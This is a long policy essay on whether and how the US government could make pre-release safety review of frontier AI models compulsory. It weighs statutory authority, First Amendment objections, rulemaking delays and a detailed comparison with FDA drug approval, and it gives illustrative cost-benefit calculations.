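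The most direct way to make a voluntary review of AI models compulsory is to threaten developers with another legal power. The threat can work even if officials are unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and officials ask for a 12-day delay, which would cost the developer $120 million. If it refuses, they might shut down its main product for 19 days, at $50 million a day, or $950 million in all. Refusing makes financial sense only if the developer puts the chance of a shutdown below 120/950, or about one in eight. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a single use of the power can influence many later decisions. Axios similarly wrote in June that Lutnick's order had in effect created a licensing regime that could reach other laboratories. The threat would lose force if a court ruled that export controls do not cover remote access to a model,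 or if developers came to see the Fable 5 order as a mistake that officials would not repeat.

Refusing a voluntary review becomes riskier when rivals comply. If every other leading developer has agreed to wait, the one that hasn't will attract attention and can no longer say the request is unreasonable by industry standards. Companies that wait also lose money to those that don't, so they have a reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Volokh describes a related slippery slope in which people prefer no restriction to an unequal one, but once a partial restriction exists, they prefer to extend it to everyone.

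Foreign competition, by contrast, gives American developers an argument for resisting a review request. In July China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which according to CNBC had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded by warning that the United States would lose the race if "we bog ourselves down". If a developer makes the same argument, part of the administration will agree.

Officials can use government contracts to put pressure on a developer without issuing an order. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that by August agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a version of ChatGPT authorised by a federal security programme. An agency is entitled to test what it buys, and it is prudent to refuse to buy an untested model. The pressure becomes coercive if the agency cancels a contract for one product because the developer would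 not delay the public launch of another. Conner suspects that OpenAI had already learned this lesson from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but he infers this from the timing of OpenAI's own defence contract, not from anything the company said.

Customers could make the review compulsory without any action by officials. A hospital's lawyers might ask why it bought a model that federal testers had not examined, and an insurer might charge more to cover it. Volokh thinks people often treat a rule's existence as evidence that the rule is justified. They may similarly treat the existence of a federal test as evidence that untested models are dangerous. This is the most speculative of the routes. Secrecy limits it, because buyers can't insist on federal approval if what that approval means is classified. If the government published the names of models that passed, the pressure could build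 quickly.

### Congress as a route to compulsion

Legislators could also make an existing practice compulsory. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

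A senator used to 30 days of voluntary access might see 45 days of compulsory access as a modest change. But the executive order's 30 days come before other trusted partners receive the model, while the 45 days in Warner's bill come before the model's release. The bill's access clause would make the tests compulsory but would not require the board's approval for a launch. How much control the board gained would depend on how it could enforce its standards.

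A separate Senate draft would go further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and letting the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Stan was summarising a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other unnamed people, and nobody had published a text. Such a law would openly create a gatekeeping power, but it would also give developers a defined way to contest a refusal, which they lacked in June.

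Neither proposal had become law by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's bill because he thought it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". His own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the November election. Compulsory tests do have supporters in both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley called for them in the Washington Post on the day Cruz blocked the bill.

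The voluntary review also seems unlikely to have caused these proposals. Warner's supporters pointed to incidents AI companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued that companies heading for enormous stock-market flotations could not be trusted to regulate themselves. If Congress would have wanted mandatory tests after those incidents anyway, the executive order did not push it toward them. In that case, the voluntary scheme might even have delayed legislation, because opponents could cite it as a reason to wait.

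### Commitments that stayed voluntary

Federal AI commitments have not moved steadily towards compulsion. In 2023 the White House said its voluntary commitments were designed to advance a "legal and policy regime" for generative AI. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hoped that they would set the stage for binding ones. Within months President Biden added a binding duty to share test results, but it lasted less than fifteen months, and the commitments themselves never became federal law.

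This is a problem for the view that voluntary schemes naturally become compulsory. The companies had agreed in public and President Biden wanted to go further, but the result did not survive a change of administration. However, this is only one case, and the election that removed his party from the White House had little to do with test results.

Officials have also relaxed their control without a court or Congress forcing them to. They cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. By 11 October they had reportedly dropped their request that developers keep new models from Britain's testers. A government determined to control every release would have had little reason to drop that request.

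The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is milder still. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls are meant to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour and to stop it from breaking into computer systems. Duball found no announced means of enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

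No promise in the accord concerns permission to release a model, which is good evidence about what the administration wanted. Trump hosted the heads of the leading laboratories for lunch at the White House in a month when the public was alarmed about AI agents breaking into computer systems, and he asked them for auditors. Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended, but Amazon is not among the signatories that Rugaber and colleagues list. Nobody announced a penalty for not signing, although it is unclear whether anyone had asked the company to sign.

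Supporters of self-regulation welcomed the framework. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step". A critic could reply that the signatories expected more to follow, since they wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start. But a law that codified these steps would require companies to hire auditors, not to ask the government before a launch.

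The accord is weaker evidence about the release review itself, because an administration can let companies audit themselves and still pressure them over a particular model. The absence of a written penalty doesn't rule out such pressure either. The Rhode Island commission's notices contained no penalty, but the wholesaler obeyed because the police also received the lists.

On 3 December the signatories agreed on a schedule with the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee.

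Within nine weeks, undated promises had acquired deadlines, which the White House published. This makes the promises slightly firmer, because journalists and members of Congress can now ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and none requires a state official to approve a model. They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company that hires one on 31 December will meet the deadline even if the first report arrives in 2029.

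## What US law would let the government require

A president could not make the voluntary review compulsory just by signing another order. As Just Security pointed out about the June order, a permit system needs a basis in statute.

The statute must also authorize the specific action officials want to take. A law that lets them collect information would not let them keep a model off the market.

### The Defense Production Act

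Both sides usually turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Biden used Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information from industry, to make developers report their safety tests. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that this power normally means taking testimony and inspecting a firm's books, records and property to find weak points in the supply of defence goods. Forcing a developer to disclose a model doesn't fit that description well. Officials could answer that a model is a company's property and that testing it is a kind of inspection, but if a court agreed, the government would gain only the power to inspect models.

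Title I of the Defense Production Act is much stronger. It lets the president make a company fill government orders first, force the company to accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. He writes that the power to put government orders first is well established, but the powers to force contracts and allocate goods are largely untested.

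The allocation power is the most likely basis for a veto. The president may allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and running a model for customers is a service, so a government lawyer could argue that the president may require testing before launch as a condition. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a similar idea, an order requiring cloud providers to refuse customers the government has not vetted. They object that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defence, not to keep products from the public.

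The wording of the Defense Production Act is also hard to apply to AI models. Before using Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might qualify, but model weights are hard to call scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. A regulation also lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that a model it has not launched is such an item.

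Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft stopgap funding bill. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that the administration was planning in October to use the act to raise fuel production.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) counted it among the more promising laws for achieving some goals of AI oversight, along with the Defense Production Act and the export regulations. Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss both it and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either to review American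 companies' models would stretch the law further than courts would probably accept.

The two assessments are compatible, because a president might use emergency powers to cut off particular foreign customers and still have no authority over a launch to Americans. Emergency powers also look less useful than they did in 2024, because the Supreme Court has since struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act. The act also protects "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech relied on that protection when it sued over Fable 5. Export control law reaches foreign customers in a similar way, but it has the problems that the Fable 5 order exposed.

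### Why old statutes will not stretch

Rozenshtein attributes the tariff ruling to the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had read its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as permission to push the country from coal towards gas and renewables. The Supreme Court ruled that such a large change to the energy market needed clearer authorisation. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

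A permit system for frontier models would almost certainly fall under the major questions doctrine, given the size of the industry. NIST would be an especially weak candidate to run one. Mark and Scher point out that its founding statute lets it set standards but not enforce them, so the president could not give CAISI, which is part of NIST, licensing power by renaming it again.

The doctrine would not defeat every use of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein notes that Congress plainly meant the law to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so a demand for priority access to an existing product should survive. The government's case weakens as its demands depart from that kind of request.

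Bullock and colleagues conclude that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Mark and Scher, who want the state to be able to hold back dangerous models, agree. Ball and Frazier, who prefer a voluntary scheme, reach the same conclusion about compulsory vetting. Congress would not have to list every step of the review, but it would have to make clear that the agency could restrict a release. The bills before Congress vary widely in how clearly they do this.

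### The time it takes to write a rule

A new act would probably leave the technical standards to an agency, which would have to write rules. The agency would have to give reasons and evidence for its choices, or a court could strike the rules down as "arbitrary and capricious". A significant rule also goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. These steps can take 240 days with a 60-day comment period. If officials had had a finished draft on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and the steps had taken all 240 days, the rule would have come out on 3 December, even with no time spent answering the comments.

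If the agency wanted to ask ten or more companies the same questions, it would also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that clearance would take up to 208 days, though the stages they list add up to 268 days once the budget office's review is included. They worry that the agency would have to repeat the process whenever its safety requirements changed.

Agencies can sometimes avoid the delay. Rules on military or foreign affairs need no public comment, and an agency can skip the comment period for "good cause". A court accepted that reason for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates, issued in response to the September 2001 attacks. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and one blocked the federal mask mandate for transport partly because officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these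 procedures entirely. That would save months but remove the main stage at which outsiders can tell an agency that its standard is wrong.

### The free-speech objection

Even a clear act of Congress has to comply with the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The argument that compulsory review would violate it has three premises:

1. A model's code, weights or output is expression that the First Amendment protects.
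2. A rule that forbids release without a permit is a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before its publication.
3. The government cannot meet the test that courts apply to prior restraints.

The best-known case supporting the first premise is *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it, which Bernstein argued stopped him from teaching the program, presenting it at conferences or posting it online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999 but did not extend protection to machine-readable object code. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

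Training code resembles Snuffle, since engineers write it, read it and discuss it. Mark and Scher argue that weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses a trillion numbers one at a time or uses them to explain an idea to a colleague. A critic could reply that this comparison undersells weights, because they produce language. But if Mark and Scher are right, the First Amendment objection is weakest for the publication of an open-weight model, which is also the release officials can never reverse.

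The argument from output is more promising for developers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases it on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source, and on a developer's right to editorial control when it chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails. For the second right, he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that some of the choices platforms make in arranging content are protected expression. Rozenshtein points out that several justices doubted how far that principle goes. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect output as the user's speech, but not as the model's. Protection for users' speech would be enough for the first premise, since a ban on release would deprive users of a tool for speaking.

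### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

Courts almost always reject an outright ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a court that it had met that test. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that information destructive enough to threaten life could also end free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing the material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

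*Progressive* helps a government that fears what technical knowledge could do, but it is a weak precedent for AI. The effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known in 1979, whereas the damage from a new model depends on who uses it, how they use it, and what defenders have already fixed. One leak also made the court's order pointless, and a reviewer's refusal to allow a model's release could become pointless too if an equally capable foreign model had published weights.

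A permit system is a different kind of restraint, because it lets expression go ahead once an official agrees. Courts tolerate such systems under conditions they developed in cases on matters such as film censorship. Mark and Scher list four:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If Congress made the review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory without changing anything else, it would probably meet only the second requirement, a time limit, which the order sets at 30 days. The threshold is classified, and the order doesn't give developers a way to go to court or assign the burden of proof.

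### Does a permit for a function restrain speech?

The main reply to the objection is that a safety test examines what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses. Requiring a licence to sell a drone does not censor the films people shoot with it, and on this view, testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network does not censor what the model says.

Several rulings on software support this reply. Courts have required sellers of trading software to register with a federal regulator, allowed a prosecution for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions, and upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed on whether software is speech, but in each case they let the government regulate what the software did. A content-neutral rule needs only to be substantially related to an important government interest. Courts have accepted highway safety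 and energy conservation as important interests.

A language model acts by producing text, so a rule that it must not explain how to make a biological weapon is a rule about content. Courts apply a much harder test to such rules, requiring a compelling interest and a narrow rule. The government can still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Keeping weapons instructions from terrorists seems at least as strong a reason for a restriction.

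The function argument therefore works best for a narrow review of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. It would be far less convincing if officials used the same permit to influence a model's political answers. Lutnick's statement that Fable had "alignment" with US interests was vague enough that a developer's lawyers could quote it to argue that officials were doing so.

A lighter scheme would still raise First Amendment questions. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that even state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may conflict with the amendment.

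### The 2025 verdict and its obstacles

Mark and Scher assess approval regulation, under which a developer needs a licence before release, and a classification scheme that would keep dangerous AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons research. They call both policies sound, provided Congress acts first. For approval regulation, they expect slow rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle than free speech. Research classification would be subject to the Pentagon Papers test because it would silence scientists outright. They advise against any blanket ban on research.

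*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) favours restricting dangerous models. Its optimism about approval regulation depends on courts treating safety tests as neutral or the danger as compelling. The project's mentor came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which describes the analysis on its page for the paper as "a starting point for future work".

A licensing law would also have to give developers a fair process. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. An AI developer could expect a similar hearing before losing a licence, except in an emergency. Courts have, for example, let officials seize diseased food before giving the owner a hearing.

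A developer that officials had singled out might also claim unequal treatment. It would need evidence like Anthropic's finding that rival models could spot the same flaws as Fable 5. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to succeed, since the government has to show only a rational basis for treating the developer differently.

### What no court has decided

As of December 2026, no court has ruled on a federal permit requirement for AI models, because Congress has never enacted one. Nobody challenged Biden's reporting duty before Trump revoked it. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit had no restriction left for a judge to remove once the Commerce Department lifted the Fable 5 controls.

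The questions that would decide a case are therefore still open: whether model weights are speech, whether a test for dangerous abilities is content-neutral, and whether the allocation power covers a model that nobody has bought. Another open question, which Mark and Scher leave out, is whether the government would owe compensation to a developer it barred from releasing a model.

A developer would have to take a risk to get a court to answer these questions. Violating an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can rule on within days.

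## The comparison with drug approval

If Congress wanted to license AI models, the FDA would be an obvious agency to copy. In a television interview on 6 May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that future AI systems that could create vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

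The White House began to back away the same evening. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy" (Mitchell (2026), *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*). The next day a senior official said Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" (Simple News Channel (2026), *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, a repost of a Politico report). In July another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" was never going to happen under Trump (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market without such an agency.

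The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, which is not quite the same as requiring proof that the drug is safe. Very toxic cancer drugs can meet this standard. According to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida guide, nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when the FDA approves it.

### How a drug reaches the market

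The figures for human trials below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, and the review targets come from its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

1. The company asks to test the drug on people. It sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. Reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", which is rare.
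2. In phase 1, which lasts several months, 20 to 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. About 70% of drugs go on to the next phase.
3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it for up to two years. Researchers learn more about side effects and how to design the final trials. About 33% of drugs go on.
4. In phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years. These trials show whether the drug works and reveal some of its rarer side effects. About 25–30% of drugs go on.
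5. The company applies for approval. The FDA's guide calls for adequate data from two large, controlled trials.
6. FDA staff review the application, aiming to finish in six months for a priority drug and ten for any other. They approve the drug or tell the company what is wrong. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, or appeal.
7. The FDA and the company settle the label, which gives the approved use, the dose and the warnings.
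8. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of problems. It can add warnings or withdraw its approval, though companies often pull a dangerous drug themselves first.

The 30-day period in the first step happens to match the window in Executive Order 14409. The FDA uses its 30 days to check a plan for giving a drug to perhaps 100 people, whereas the order's 30 days cover the government's whole examination of a model.

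Based on the product of the three pass rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The health-data company IQVIA used a different method and put the industry's success rate at 10.8% in 2023, the highest since 2018 (IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*). Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

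Estimates of the cost per approved drug vary widely, mostly because economists disagree about how to count failures and the cost of capital. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated about $2.6 billion in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) found a median of just under $1 billion.

The FDA approves most of the drugs that companies submit. According to preliminary figures in the FDA report, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 on the first attempt. In calendar 2025 it approved 46 drugs never before sold in the United States (FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*). The approval rates leave out the drugs that companies abandon before applying, which is the hidden effect Carpenter described, so they may make the FDA look more lenient than it is.

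### Two ways to be wrong

An agency with a veto can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. American drug law developed mainly in response to harmful products. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to object.

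The FDA's 60-day limit on reviewing new drugs nearly let in thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit it, which restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad traced the birth defects to the drug. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

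The thalidomide case is the best-known argument for letting a reviewer delay a product. Frances Kelsey's delay at the FDA worked because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and its harm was discovered while she held up approval. If nobody had learned anything in that time, she would only have postponed the damage. A 30-day review of an AI model is likewise useful only if testers find a danger or defenders fix their systems before the review ends.

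Officials tend to get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the victims are easier to identify. Parents can tell Congress what an approved drug did to their child, but a patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval may never have heard of it. Miller, the former FDA official, has recalled that in 1982 his team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, but that his supervisor hesitated because a quick approval would look bad if something went wrong.

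This imbalance is weaker when people know what they are waiting for. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients who could name the experimental drugs they wanted protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency sped up access. Users of frontier models can be just as well informed. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, its customers knew what they had lost, and security specialists protested. People are much less likely to complain about a model that a developer quietly abandons.

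The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by caution in drug approval in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the drop to the law. He found little evidence that the law had kept out many useless drugs, and estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

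Critics pointed out that new drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, and that they also became scarcer in countries without the American law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair comparison, the American rules caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

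Later experience suggests that an agency can cut delays without giving up its veto. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the FDA has committed to deadlines in return. In its report, the FDA credits the fees with significantly faster reviews and no loss of rigour. The agency has an interest in defending the fees, which Congress must renew every five years, but reviews did become much faster than around 1990, when they commonly took two years or more. Of the 29 standard applications for novel products from fiscal 2024 that were due for a decision by September 2025, the FDA decided 27 on time.

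Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed their data. If officials had to approve or reject an AI model within 30 days, they would face the same pressure as the deadline approached.

### When a review is worth the delay

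A simple calculation can weigh the two errors against each other. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous, s the share of the harm that a review would prevent, and L the loss if a dangerous model goes out unreviewed. Let d be the days of delay and B the benefit that the public loses on each of those days. The review pays if

p × s × L > d × B

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous release would cause $50 billion of harm, that a review would prevent half of that harm, and that the model would bring the public $20 million of benefit a day. A 30-day review costs $600 million in lost benefit. It prevents $25 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 600 million ÷ 25 billion, or 2.4%. A 90-day review costs three times as much, so p must be above 7.2%.

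The answer depends heavily on L:

| Loss from a dangerous release (L) | A 30-day review pays if p exceeds | A 90-day review pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 24% | 72% |
| $50 billion | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| $500 billion | 0.24% | 0.72% |

Two people who agree on the rest of the calculation can still disagree about the review if one is imagining a bank outage and the other a pandemic. Averaging the possible losses doesn't settle the disagreement, because the average depends heavily on how likely the rare disaster is. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a $5 billion loss nine times out of ten and a $500 billion loss the tenth time. The average loss is then $54.5 billion, of which $50 billion comes from the rare disaster, and a 30-day review is worth its cost if p is above 2.2%. If the disaster would happen only one time in a hundred, the average loss falls to about $10 billion and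 p must be above 12%. Officials can't learn which estimate is right by testing a single model.

The calculation is more useful for deciding how long a review should last. If p is 5% and L is $50 billion, a 30-day review is worth the cost. Another 60 days would cost $1.2 billion more, and to justify that they would have to prevent an additional 48% of the harm. Since the first 30 days already prevent half, the longer review would have to prevent almost all the harm.

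Some adjustments favour review. Days of review that the developer would have spent on its own testing anyway add no delay. L is also larger for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it after release. But reviewers may hold back a safe model by mistake, and the formula leaves out that harm.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and the maker may promote it only for that use. Doctors can still prescribe it for other uses, called off-label uses. This is allowed partly because a trained professional decides whether the drug suits the patient. A frontier model has no single stated use, so nearly everything people do with it would be off-label, and they usually use it without a professional's involvement.

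Reviewers could instead test for particular abuses, as the executive order proposes with its hacking threshold. But a hacking test measures only danger, while drug reviewers weigh side effects against the benefits a company has to show. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws could fail the test because of the same ability that makes it valuable to defenders.

A drug is also a stable product. Each pill should match the ones in the trials, and the FDA must approve major changes to the ingredients or packaging. In fiscal 2025 companies submitted 1,667 manufacturing changes that needed approval in advance, more than 20 times the number of applications for novel products. The FDA aims to review each change within four months. Developers alter AI models far more often, sometimes for safety reasons. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards within nineteen days, and a four-month review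 would have delayed the repair's release to users. An AI regulator could avoid such delays by letting developers add safeguards first and report them afterwards. The FDA already allows some manufacturing changes without prior approval.

Drug trials have agreed endpoints, the results that researchers decide in advance to measure. A trial of a blood pressure drug, for example, measures blood pressure. AI has few such endpoints. *Certified Safe* lists five main obstacles to approving frontier models, including the difficulty of writing a complete list of what a safe model must demonstrate and of designing reliable experiments for each item.

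Unlike patients in a drug trial, some users of an AI model try to make it fail. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a bad reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, but each later reaction harms only one person. If one user in 10,000 finds a way past a model's safeguards, that user can post it online, and thousands of others can use it the same day. A sample of ordinary users therefore gives testers little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model, so they have to search for the worst case.

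The FDA has not decided how to review generative AI, even for medical devices, whose uses are much narrower. In 2026 it asked for comments on rating such devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the idea but warned that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools. The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

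The requirement that companies produce and pay for the evidence, which FDA staff then check, would transfer more easily to AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of modern AI, said on a podcast in October 2026 that drug makers spend about a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement (IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026)).

Under the executive order, by contrast, government testers examine the model themselves. CAISI had about 30 staff in May 2026 and had received $30 million since 2024, according to an America First Policy Institute brief cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Such a small body could cover more models if it checked developers' evidence instead of producing its own, but a developer could then choose tests it expected to pass. The FDA limits this problem by examining trial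 plans before the trials begin, so an AI regulator would probably have to get involved well before release.

### Proposals for an FDA-like body

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed that companies should need an agency's approval before selling certain complex algorithms. Sam Altman supported a similar approach in 2023, when he told the Senate that OpenAI favoured licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. By June 2026, however, the company was objecting to government-approved access as a long-term arrangement.

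*Certified Safe* gives one of the most detailed designs, and bases it mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft. The aviation agency and the manufacturer work out the tests for each design together, which suits a product that keeps changing more than a fixed set of trials would. For AI, the process would apply to any model whose planned training used more computing power than a set threshold:

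- Before training, the developer would need the regulator's permission, and would have to submit a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and its security measures.
- During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one.
- After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
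- If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use and for continued monitoring.

The process starts before training because a review at release comes too late to prevent some harms. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a company can use a dangerous model internally without launching it. *Certified Safe* also argues that few models would need review and that developers build them in roughly the same stages. But it concedes that a computing threshold may not separate dangerous models from safe ones. If the threshold doesn't, the regulator would either have many more applications to read or miss models it should have examined.

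Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for much of his career, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it into an app. Regulators also cannot reliably estimate the odds of harms, which may spread from one system to another. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and think that experience with lighter rules and better tests could make it more workable, which is a reason to improve the tests before creating a veto.

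Another critic, Katherine Mangu-Ward of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects to the principle. She doubts that politicians will foresee where AI is heading when the best technologists are struggling to (Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*). Requiring developers to prove their case would partly answer her objection, because officials could judge the evidence without predicting the technology's future. But officials would still have to know what evidence to demand.

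Fortune's commentary *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) rejects judging models in advance by their capabilities. The comparison in its title is weak, since a model has no liberty to lose and governments restrict explosives because of what they can do. The commentary is more persuasive as a warning that capability alone is a poor predictor of how much harm a well-guarded model will cause.

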